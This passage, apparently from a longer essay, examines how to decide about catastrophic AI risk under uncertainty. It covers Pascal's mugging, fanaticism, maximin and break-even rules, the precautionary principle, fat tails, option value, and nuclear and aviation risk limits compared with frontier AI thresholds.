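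The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replies that the time of perils can matter even if it is unlikely. If there is a 1% chance that later risk falls to 0.01%, and it otherwise stays at 10%, the project above is worth 0.01 × 10*v* + 0.99 × 0.01*v*, or about 0.11*v*. That is 11 times its value if later risk is certain to stay at 10%. So calling the case for a time of perils "inconclusive", as Thorstad did, isn't enough to dismiss it.

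In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad answers that somebody has to argue for the 1%. The time of perils hypothesis makes several strong claims, namely that risk is very high now, that it will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will stay low for a million years or longer. Anyone can invent other futures with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator named Carol tortures everyone for ages, and most of them deserve almost no weight. Yetter-Chappell replies that the 1% was only an illustration, and that the time of perils is far more credible than Carol. Yetter-Chappell is right about how expected value works, but Thorstad is right that the probability needs an argument, because the answer depends on it. At one in 1,000, this time of perils roughly doubles the project's value. At one in a million, it adds almost nothing, unless later risk falls well below 0.01%.

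### Pascal's mugging

If a 1% chance of an enormous future can decide the matter, can a one in a trillion chance do so too? Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, described this problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the answer is no. That number has too many digits to write down in the observable universe. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but unless the chance that the threat is real is zero or unimaginably small, the expected loss of life outweighs the five dollars.

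Bostrom, in *Pascal's mugging* (2009), turned the threat into an offer to the philosopher Blaise Pascal. As Russell (2022) retells it in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life in return for Pascal's wallet. If Pascal thinks the promise has a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being true, the offer is worth 100 happy days in expectation, so he hands over the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more days.

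Yudkowsky would rather doubt his own understanding of rationality than pay the mugger, but he found it hard to say what was wrong with the calculation. One possible answer is that larger promises are less believable. If a promise's probability falls faster than its size rises, the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. This seems right for ordinary boasts. But as Yudkowsky later pointed out in *Pascal's Muggle*, someone who starts with a small enough probability would have to keep disbelieving even after the mugger snapped their fingers and a giant figure appeared in the sky.

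The mugger might also be lying about which choice leads to harm. Perhaps the magic punishes people who pay. With no evidence either way, the two possibilities may roughly cancel out, which justifies refusing to pay. But this is a poor reason to ignore AI, because there is evidence about the direction of at least some effects. The biosecurity experts, for instance, expected safeguards to lower the risk of an epidemic and could explain how. Bostrom's 10⁻²⁰ is more like the mugger's offer, because nobody could tell whether a project changes the risk by so little, or even in which direction.

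### Fanatical, timid or inconsistent

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that even a tiny chance of a large enough payoff is better than a certain benefit. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as holding for any certain benefit, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, with the payoff needed always being finite.

To show how hard this is to accept, Wilkinson imagines someone with $2,000 to give away. One charity would use it to buy bednets and would certainly save a person from malaria. The other does speculative physics that has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the far future. A fanatic gives to the physicists, and would do the same if the bednets saved a billion people. (The same goes for a finite number of minds, if it is large enough.)

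It is surprisingly hard to find a rule that stops enormous stakes from making tiny probabilities decisive. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, which seems well worth the risk. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by another 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and dies that night.

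Each trade looked good on its own, but the whole series looks mad. Someone who accepts the result is what Beckstead and Thomas call reckless, a view much the same as fanaticism. Someone who refuses one of the trades is timid, which means that at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a tiny fall in its probability. The only other way out is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the final ticket is not better than the first. A person with those preferences could pay to trade tickets and end up with the original ticket and less money.

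Timidity is harder to defend once one looks at how to achieve it. One simple way is to put an upper limit on how good things can get. But if 10 billion years of happy life already comes very close to the limit, 10⁸⁰ years is hardly any better. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin toss in which heads brings 10 billion happy years and tails brings an hour of misery. Someone with this limit would refuse to exchange this toss for one in which heads brings 10⁸⁰ happy years and tails brings an hour and one second of misery. A limit on the total value of the world has another odd result. If enough people lived good lives in ancient Egypt or in distant galaxies, the world is already close to the limit, and helping people today would achieve almost nothing.

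Wilkinson adds a problem about scale. Suppose Ana would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for a one in a million chance of saving some huge number of lives, but would not give up saving 1,000 lives for certain in exchange for a one in a million chance of saving any number. If the huge number is also multiplied by 1,000, the second choice is the first on a larger scale, so it is hard to see why her answer should change. Ana could avoid this by refusing to give up any certain benefit, even a trivial one, for a one in a million chance. But then there must be two almost identical probabilities, somewhere between one in a million and certainty, where saving trillions of lives at the lower probability is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

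Wilkinson concludes that fanaticism is the least bad option and defends part of this case against later critics in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* (2023). He gives little weight to the feeling that fanaticism is absurd, because people are poor judges of small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. This is a reason to distrust quick reactions to small probabilities, but it doesn't show that careful reflection would favour the physicists over the bednets.

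Fanaticism has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas consider a version of the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible payoff adds one unit to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Whatever the gamble pays, a person who maximises expected value would trade the payoff for another try. By that standard, the gamble is better than every one of its possible results, which makes little sense. Beckstead and Thomas also show that, on weak further assumptions, a reckless person would prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any guaranteed finite reward. Such a person might ignore AI and spend their life seeking an infinite reward in heaven.

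The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel rejects the choice in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can put it aside when it gives absurd answers about enormous values. Most people would probably treat the mugger this way. But this approach leaves open when the theory stops working, which someone unsure about Bostrom's argument needs to know.

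### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The most direct way to resist fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a letter in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019. According to Thorstad, Monton's threshold is 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, or one in 2 quadrillion. Earlier writers proposed much higher thresholds. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, and the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million.

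Monton's main argument is that people only live once. Someone who takes the same good bet thousands of times can expect to come out ahead, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a one-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson accepts that this argument has some force when people choose for themselves. He thinks it has less when they try to improve the world, because the result then depends on the choices of a great many people, and some of their unlikely bets will succeed.

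Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also causes problems. In a lottery with 10 quadrillion tickets, each of which wins a different wonderful prize, the probability of each prize is below Monton's threshold. A person who ignored them all would see no value in a ticket that is certain to win. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the very best and very worst outcomes, whose combined probability is below the threshold. But the repaired rule still gives strange results near the threshold. It treats a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives as no better than a slightly higher chance of creating one. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff still beats any certain benefit, so the rule permits some bets that seem almost as fanatical as those it excludes.

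### One donor or the whole effort

Most estimates put the probability of an AI catastrophe far above all these thresholds. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction by 2100 is 380 times Condorcet's one in 100,000. The chance that a particular person or grant prevents a catastrophe can be far smaller. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Greaves and William MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If the effect is proportional to the money, a $1 million grant has a one in 100 million chance, and a $1,000 donation one in 100 billion.

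Borel's threshold would then rule out every grant below $100 million, while Monton's would allow any donation above five cents. Neither result is much help. A foundation could also split its $1 billion into 1,000 grants, each below Borel's threshold, even though the same researchers would do the same work. If a threshold makes sense at all, it has to apply to the whole programme.

Greaves and MacAskill compare such spending with seat belts. The risk of dying on a 500-mile drive is about one in a million, and nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that people don't decide about seat belts one trip at a time. They adopt a habit that protects them against a lifetime risk of about one in 100. Wearing a seat belt also requires almost no sacrifice, so the example doesn't show that people should make large sacrifices for one-in-a-million chances.

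Safety rules work the same way. Suppose a maintenance check prevents a crash on one flight in 100 million. No passenger would notice the difference, but over 40 million flights a year the check prevents an average of two crashes every five years. Voting is similar, because voters together decide who wins even though each one will almost certainly make no difference. If a voter has a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $1,000 to each of 30 million people, the vote is worth $3,000 to the country in expectation.

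Pascal's mugging is different because cooperation doesn't help. If everyone on Earth gave the mugger a wallet, the chance that the magic is real would be no higher. With AI, a thousand research teams have a better chance than one of finding a way to control advanced systems, and a testing rule protects more people if every company follows it. So a small individual contribution is no objection in itself, provided the whole effort has a reasonable chance of success. If Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is right, their programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which is small but not extraordinary.

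The comparison with flights is still imperfect. There are millions of flights, so the number of crashes prevented will be close to the expected number. Extinction can happen only once, so everyone who works to prevent it is betting on the same event. If AI turns out to be safe anyway, all their work will have been unnecessary, however many of them there were. Their long shots will not average out, which weakens Wilkinson's reply to Monton. People have to be willing to pay for something that will probably make no difference, as the town did when it repaired its dam.

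The small size of an individual's chance of making a difference also matters when it is unclear whether their action helps or harms. Voters usually know which candidate their vote helps, but a donor may not know whether a grant will make AI safer or help a company build dangerous systems sooner. If the donor expects a one in 100 billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, an equally small chance of causing one cancels it out, and nobody can measure either chance.

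The claim that AI safety is worth billions of times more than other good causes also relies on several unlikely things all being true. Suppose $1 billion has a one in 100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, there is a 1% chance that risk later falls to almost nothing, and there is a one in a billion chance that the future then holds as many people as Bostrom imagines. The chance that the money secures that future is 10⁻¹⁶, which is below even Monton's threshold. Thorstad makes the same point without these numbers, arguing that each appeal to a small probability makes the remaining case more fanatical. The case for protecting people alive today needs only the first probability, so it can succeed even if it is right to ignore the other two.

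## How should one decide when the probability is unknown?

Even the most modest version of the argument, which counts only people alive today, needs a probability that the effort will avert a catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable one. In 1921 the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each distinguished risk, where people can attach probabilities to outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. Roulette involves risk, while Keynes's examples of uncertainty included the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in 20 years.

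In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) describes a case between the two, called bounded uncertainty, in which people know only that a probability lies within certain limits. AI risk probably belongs here, with the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried experts' 20% from the adversarial collaboration as rough limits.

Some economists deny that uncertainty in this sense exists. Milton Friedman thought one could treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices, such as turning down house insurance, imply one. Sunstein replies that one could infer probabilities from the behaviour of two Labradors in the same way. A probability inferred from a choice may not be a good guide to action.

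### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government has to decide whether to take precautions against advanced AI. The precautions cost 1 and would prevent a loss of 100 if AI turns out to be dangerous.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | −1 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −100 | 0 |

Each option is better in only one column, so the government needs a rule for choosing between them.

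A decision-maker who follows maximin compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the least bad. If the worst case is a loss of 1 with precautions and 100 without them, the decision-maker takes precautions.

The statistician Leonard Savage thought this too pessimistic and proposed minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. Taking precautions has a regret of 1 if AI is safe, and doing nothing has a regret of 99 if AI is dangerous. The government picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is again precautions.

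Break-even analysis asks how likely the danger would have to be for precautions to be worthwhile. They are worthwhile if the probability exceeds their cost divided by the loss they avoid, so precautions that cost 1 and avoid a loss of 100 have a threshold of 1%. The threshold alone doesn't settle the decision, but judging whether the probability is above 1% is easier than estimating it. The worried experts' estimate of 20% is well above the threshold, and the sceptics' 0.12% is well below it. If the precautions cost 0.1, both groups should support them, and if they cost 25, neither should. The dispute about the probability matters only if the cost is between 0.12 and 20.

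Precautions may also fail. If they work one time in five, they reduce the average loss when AI is dangerous by only 20, from 100 to 80, and their cost of 1 brings the total to 81. The next table shows what happens if precautions are unreliable, expensive or both.

| Precautions | Worst loss, with and without | Greatest regret, with and without | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 1, always work | 1 and 100 | 1 and 99 | 1% |
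| Cost 1, work one time in five | 81 and 100 | 1 and 19 | 5% |
| Cost 30, always work | 30 and 100 | 30 and 70 | 30% |
| Cost 30, work one time in five | 110 and 100 | 30 and 0 | None |

Both maximin and minimax regret favour precautions in the first three rows. In the last row, precautions are worse whether or not AI is dangerous, so every rule rejects them. Break-even analysis distinguishes among the first three rows. A threshold of 30% is higher than any of the survey medians, so someone who trusts those surveys would refuse precautions that maximin and minimax regret recommend.

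When the only choice is whether to pay for a precaution that always works, following maximin or minimax regret is equivalent to assuming a particular probability of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost 100, a government following maximin will pay up to 100 for the precaution, as if the catastrophe were certain. Under minimax regret it will pay up to 50, as if the chance were one in two. People who adopt these rules to avoid relying on a doubtful probability therefore act on one that is higher than most experts would give.

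Oddly, a strict follower of maximin would also reject the precautions. The figure of 81 is an average, and a strict follower would look only at the worst case, in which the precautions fail and the total loss is 101. Doing nothing can lose at most 100. The strict follower would therefore give up a one in five chance of preventing a disaster to avoid an extra loss of 1.

### Choosing between the rules

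Bengio has written that scientific decision theory leads to the precautionary principle. The theory is less decisive than that. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that it does not rank maximin, minimax regret and averaging over subjective probabilities. Each is at most a reasonable way to proceed. (Their own subject is whether AI will handle missing data better than people do.)

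They care more about which possibilities a person puts in the table. A person who leaves out a realistic one shows what they call "incredible certitude", but including everything imaginable ignores good evidence. Even a careful person may struggle to list the possibilities for AI because, as Carpenter and colleagues argue, nobody has yet thought of many of the possible harms.

Maximin works best under three conditions that Sunstein takes from the philosopher John Rawls: people can't assign probabilities, they care little about what they could gain above the safe minimum, and the risky option could have an outcome they can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates these conditions with a choice between two gambles. The first brings either $100 or a bullet, and the second $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, almost anyone would choose the second and give up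 the chance of an extra $50.

The condition about gains is the hardest one to meet for AI. A company that spends a few weeks testing a model before release gives up little, so the gamble resembles Gardiner's. A society that gives up advanced AI for good might lose cures for major diseases, which it can't claim to care little about.

Following maximin can also leave no money for anything else. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 20 possible catastrophes of unknown probability and 20 lesser harms with known probabilities, from 1% to 90%, each expensive to prevent. If the society follows maximin, it might spend all it has on preventing one of the possible catastrophes and have nothing left to prevent a very bad harm that is 90% likely.

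The trouble with minimax regret is that adding an option the government would reject can change its choice between the others. With the precautions that cost 30 and always work, the greatest regret is 30, compared with 70 without them, so the government takes them. Now suppose it could also speed up AI, for a gain of 60 if AI is safe and a loss of 150 if it is dangerous. The greatest regret from speeding up is 120, and the greatest regret from doing nothing is still 70. But the greatest regret from taking precautions rises to 90, because they now fall that far short of the best result if AI is safe. The government therefore drops the precautions and does nothing.

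*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) reports that such reversals are very common under minimax regret. A decision-maker can avoid them by choosing as if they had probabilities and maximised expected value, but the choice then depends on the doubtful probability again.

Break-even analysis is the most useful of the three when people can at least agree on upper and lower limits for the benefits. Sunstein points out that if a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, the government should adopt it without knowing where in that range they fall. The method fails when the benefits could be either well above or well below the cost, as with a long halt to AI development.

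### The precautionary principle

Supporters of the precautionary principle often start from early warnings that governments ignored, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. Asbestos is a well-known example. The weak form of the principle, found in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. A group of environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 proposed a stronger form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

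The weak form rebuts the argument that the government should do nothing about AI because nobody has proved it dangerous. It doesn't settle whether precautions that cost 30 are "cost-effective", which is what people mostly disagree about.

Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing", because inaction and regulation can both be dangerous. Suppose that halting AI would prevent a cure that would save as many lives as dangerous AI would take. A government then risks the same number of deaths by halting AI that would have been safe as by allowing AI that is dangerous. It cannot prove either choice harmless, so the strong principle forbids both.

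Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they assume that nature is safer than technology. They take deaths from cancer for granted but would blame someone for deaths caused by a new machine.

Past appeals to precaution also give people reason to be careful about using maximin. The political theorist Jon Elster defended applying it to nuclear power in 1983, and in 2006 Gardiner thought genetically modified crops were a good case for it. Sunstein considers both examples badly out of date. Where countries burned coal instead of building reactors, the resulting air pollution killed people.

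Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law. Together with the human right to life, they argue, it obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. Opponents consider such threats imaginary. For example, the trade group Chamber of Progress complained that a Californian AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would force developers to engage in "speculative fiction". Even if courts accepted the obligation, a state might claim to meet it with anything from a reporting rule to a ban, so governments would still need to weigh the costs.

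Gardiner limits precaution to realistic threats, which excludes Pascal's mugger, but deciding which threats are realistic requires a judgement about probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) identifies a similar problem in the debate about whether AI systems might suffer. People can't apply a principle that takes effect above some probability of sentience if they can't tell whether a system exceeds that threshold. The problem is less serious for catastrophic risks if the threshold is low enough. If it were one in 1,000, even the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would put the risk from AI just above it.

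Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, still defends special measures against the very worst outcomes, partly because people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a huge disaster. Politicians also tend to delay action when the costs are immediate and the benefits will arrive long after they have left office. These tendencies are reasons to correct for known mistakes, which does not require maximin.

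Sunstein (2020) argues in *Maximin* that maximin is "a terrible idea" in most regulation, but becomes attractive when probabilities are unknown and avoiding the worst case requires giving up little. Safety testing easily meets that standard, but a permanent ban on advanced AI does not. For cases in between, Sunstein admits that no simple rule works and somebody has to use judgement. Sunstein thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the danger is catastrophic and waiting for more evidence would be unwise, and names AI as a possible case.

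### Fat tails

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman keeps expected value but reaches a more radical conclusion about climate change. He argues that ignorance itself can make the worst outcomes dominate the calculation.

Larger disasters are usually less likely than smaller ones, so how much they add to the expected loss depends on how fast the probability falls as the damage rises. If a disaster ten times as bad is 100 times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much, and the very worst disasters hardly matter. If it is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much. The contribution then doubles with each further tenfold increase in damage, so the worst disasters matter most.

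A probability distribution has a thin tail if probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes become more extreme, and a fat tail if it falls more slowly. Ordinary data may not show which kind of tail a distribution has. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) fits one curve of each kind to estimates of how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both curves give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. For at least 10°C, the thin-tailed curve gives about one in 1.4 million and the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4%, which is 20,000 times as high.

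Not knowing how widely outcomes vary makes the tails of a forecast fatter. Suppose the true probability distribution has thin tails, but nobody knows how wide it is. A careful forecaster has to average over all the possible widths, and the widest distributions account for nearly all the probability of an extreme outcome. More data would help with ordinary outcomes but much less with extreme ones, because the data contain so few of them.

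The last step is that a lost dollar hurts a poor person more than a rich one. In the formula Weitzman uses, the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero. With a fat tail, this makes the expected value of one more unit of future consumption infinite, which would then imply that people today should give up almost everything to make the worst futures slightly less bad.

Weitzman does not recommend that. To get a finite answer, he limits the loss using something like the value of a statistical life, applied to civilisation or the natural world as a whole. The right policy then depends heavily on the limit he chooses. Economists can estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay for safety products such as bicycle helmets, but there is no similar market from which to estimate the value of a civilisation.

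Critics can reasonably say that the infinity comes more from the formula than from the climate, since people can't lose more than everything they have. The same formula would also require almost unlimited spending on every other fat-tailed threat, and a society can't spend nearly all its income on each one.

A fat tail also matters little if the damage is mild. In a well-known climate model, warming of 10°C reduces world output by 19%. If that happened in 200 years, it would be equivalent to the economy growing at 1.9% a year instead of 2% until then. Weitzman finds such mild damage unconvincing but has no objective way to find the right figure. He is more committed to the basic idea than to the mathematics, and that idea survives the objections. An analyst who leaves out the most extreme outcomes because they are unlikely may be leaving out most of the expected loss.

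Weitzman's argument adds little to the case for prioritising the risk of human extinction from AI. Extinction has a fixed death toll among people now alive, so its expected toll among them depends only on its probability. Weitzman could also draw on 22 published studies of how the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and nothing comparable exists for AI.

The basic idea is more useful for catastrophes short of extinction. On the 2026 expert panel's figures for 2050, an AI disaster that kills a tenth of humanity is about 16 million times as deadly as one that kills 50 people, but only about 12 to 62 times less likely. A 1% chance of 800 million deaths is 8 million expected deaths, whereas a 62% chance of 50 deaths is 31. These figures are judgements about events that nobody has seen, but if they are even roughly right, AI risk has a very fat tail, and policies aimed only at the typical accident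 would miss most of the expected harm.

AI also differs from climate change because its best outcomes may be as extreme as its worst. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) considers scenarios ranging from human extinction to unprecedented growth and abundance, all with highly uncertain probabilities. The fat-tail argument for stopping because of the worst outcomes can therefore also support going ahead because of the best ones.

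### What waiting is worth

When a harm is irreversible and people are still learning about it, a government benefits from keeping its choice open. Investors pay for the same thing when they buy an option, which lets them decide later whether to buy a share at a fixed price. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) proposes that regulators likewise pay now to be able to prevent an irreversible harm later.

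Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, a dangerous system would cause a loss of 100, and precautions that always work cost 30. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 10, so a government that had to decide today would do nothing. Now suppose it can delay the system for a year at a cost of 2, and tests during that year will show whether the system is dangerous. The government would then pay the 30 only if the system is dangerous, which lowers the expected loss to 2 + 0.1 × 30, or 5. Waiting is better than doing nothing whenever the chance of danger is above about 3%.

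The benefit of delay comes entirely from what people learn. If the tests reveal nothing, the government has spent 2 and faces the same decision as before. This weakens the case for delay, because participants in the adversarial collaboration expected to learn little by 2030 that would narrow their disagreement. A delay is more valuable if researchers use it for work they couldn't otherwise finish in time, or if it comes when they can study the system itself, as Bostrom recommends.

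People on both sides can appeal to option value. Someone who wants to build AI quickly can say that governments should wait for better evidence before they regulate. US guidance in force until 2023 told agencies to consider deferring a decision when they lacked data, though it warned that delay has costs. Someone who fears AI can use the same argument to say that companies should wait before they build. The side postponing the irreversible step has the stronger claim to wait. Nobody could recall an AI that had permanently escaped human control, whereas a legislature can repeal an unnecessary law.

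Delay also has irreversible effects. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) points out that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time only runs forward. Someone who dies a year before a cure arrives has lost everything. Extinction differs in that it also ends everyone's ability to choose again. Option value is a reason to count that as a further loss, but it doesn't show that this loss outweighs the lives lost while people wait. Whether it does depends on how large the risk is and how quickly a delay would reduce it.

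Rivals can also make a precaution less effective. Bengio accepts that precaution would be enough if everyone could coordinate perfectly, because people could refrain from dangerous experiments even if they never learned to control a superintelligence. But if one company stops alone, a competitor may build the same system. If there is a one in five chance that its rivals will stop too, its pause works one time in five. At a cost of 30, this pause falls in the last row of the table and isn't worth it however likely the danger is. An agreement that rivals kept would move the same pause up a row, to a break-even probability of 30%, and sharing the cost could lower that further.

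This objection is weaker against measures that work whatever competitors do. A laboratory that screens its DNA orders makes an attack harder even if other laboratories don't screen theirs, though a determined attacker may look for one that doesn't.

*Pacing the Frontier* calls for ways to slow AI development jointly, which would be an option in this sense. Even someone who thinks a slowdown will probably never be necessary could support developing them, because preparing would mostly take diplomacy and research into how countries could check on each other. But governments would have to start early, since AI may advance faster than they can negotiate a treaty.

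## What level of catastrophic risk is tolerable?

Regulators in other industries also have to make decisions about disasters that may never happen. Many set limits in advance on how much risk a power station or an aircraft may impose on people.

### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

Some limits protect each individual. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024). Many industries also have a middle zone, in which operators must keep adding protections until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth.

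The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) compares the danger from a reactor with dangers that people already face. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* explains that, for someone living within a mile of a plant, the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident should be no higher than 0.1% of the risk of dying in any other accident. Accidents kill somewhat more than one American in 2,000 each year, so this comes to around 1 in 2 million a year. The NRC calls these figures goals, not limits.

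Limits on each person's risk don't account for how many people die in a single accident, so regulators often add a curve that sets a lower maximum frequency for accidents with higher death tolls. In a simple version, accidents that kill ten times as many people are tolerable only if they happen a tenth as often. Countries differ widely in where they draw the curve. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable under British rules on transporting dangerous substances. The Swiss figure for tunnels and fixed installations is 1 in a billion.

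Regulators also limit the probability of failures themselves. In US aviation, a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying and landing safely should have at most a 1 in a billion chance of occurring per flight-hour. In 1983 the NRC adopted a trial goal of less than one core melt per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. It left this goal out of its final policy in 1986, but its staff still proposed using the figure as a subsidiary target in NRC (1997). For a large release of radioactive material, the NRC proposed a much stricter figure of one per million years, because a melted core need not harm anyone if the containment building holds.

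### AI estimates in the same units

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% over ten years implies an average risk of at least 1.05% a year, since a 98.95% chance of surviving each year gives about a 90% chance of surviving all ten. Because everyone dies in the outcome Hubinger describes, this is also each person's own risk. It is about 100 times Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000. Everyone on Earth is exposed to this risk all the time, and per hour it is about 1,200 times the aviation figure.

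The next table converts several of the earlier estimates in the same way, assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that the risk is the same each year.

| Estimate | Average yearly risk | Compared with 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: above 10% in ten years | Above 1 in 95 | More than 100 times |
| AI experts, 2022: 3% by 2100 | 1 in 2,600 | 4 times |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 0.38% by 2100 | 1 in 20,000 | Half |
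| Sceptics, 2023: 0.12% by 2100 | 1 in 64,000 | A sixth |

Even the sceptics' figure is about 16 times the level that Britain's nuclear regulator considers broadly acceptable. It falls in the middle zone, where an operator would have to keep reducing the risk until the cost became grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

A limit that accounts for the death toll is far stricter. Extending the simple curve from the British transport rule to 8 billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 80 billion a year. The sceptics' estimate is more than a million times higher. But nobody designed these curves for human extinction, and no safety argument is reliable enough to establish a probability that low.

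The comparison is imperfect mainly because the numbers come from different kinds of evidence. Nuclear engineers measure how often pumps and valves fail and combine the results in a model of the plant, while the AI figures are personal judgements. A regulator who sees a high figure for a reactor can look for the part responsible, but Hubinger's 10% isn't broken down by cause. The NRC left sabotage out of its goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and deliberate misuse of AI raises the same difficulty.

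Nuclear risk estimates also involve judgement. At least five large power reactors have melted down, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide. That is about one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, a higher rate than the American target, though not all of these reactors had to meet it. The NRC tells its staff to treat calculated risks as one consideration among several and requires multiple layers of protection in case the calculations are wrong.

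The benefits of AI and nuclear power also differ. In 1980 the NRC's advisers estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours it produced, and they proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths for a nuclear plant producing the same amount. AI has no such obvious alternative to compare it with. If it could cure most diseases, people might reasonably accept more risk from it than from a power station, but this seems unlikely to justify 100 times the risk if they could get the same cures more safely by waiting a little longer.

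### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Stuart Russell has argued that AI developers, like nuclear operators, should have to show that their systems are safe enough before running them. Koessler and colleagues examine how a company could do this with risk thresholds, which are limits on how likely a given harm is allowed to be. For example, a company might refuse to release any model that raised the chance of a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points.

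In 2024 the leading companies appeared to have no such limits. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead used capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with a weapon. Twelve companies have since published safety frameworks, which Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed against 65 criteria.

Capability thresholds are popular because companies can test what a model can do. To estimate the risk, they would also need to know how many people would misuse the model, how competent those people are and how well society's defences would work. The same model could be fairly safe in a country that screens DNA orders and dangerous in one that doesn't. Governments hold some of the information needed to estimate the risk and may keep it secret.

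Risk thresholds let a company treat different dangers consistently, by setting the same limit on expected deaths from cyberattacks and from epidemics. They also make it harder for the company to see a test result first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But a company that has to stay below 0.01 percentage points has a strong incentive to estimate 0.009. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that a different assessor estimate each step towards the harm, with none of them judging the overall risk.

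For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds. This is a sensible compromise while the risk estimates are so poor. But a company that relies on a capability threshold still accepts some level of risk, and outsiders can't object to that level unless the company discloses it.

Thresholds set for individual companies can also allow more total risk than anyone intended. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, notes that society accepts the combined risk from all companies. If ten companies each ran an independent risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the total would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. A company might also argue that its model adds little danger because a competitor is about to release a similar one, but if every company could use that excuse, none would have to be careful.

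### A monthly ceiling

Soon after *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggested as an example a limit on existential risk of 1% per company per month, to be enforced through outside assessors with the same access as employees. Over a year, this limit would allow a risk of 11.4% from each company and about 30% from three companies combined.

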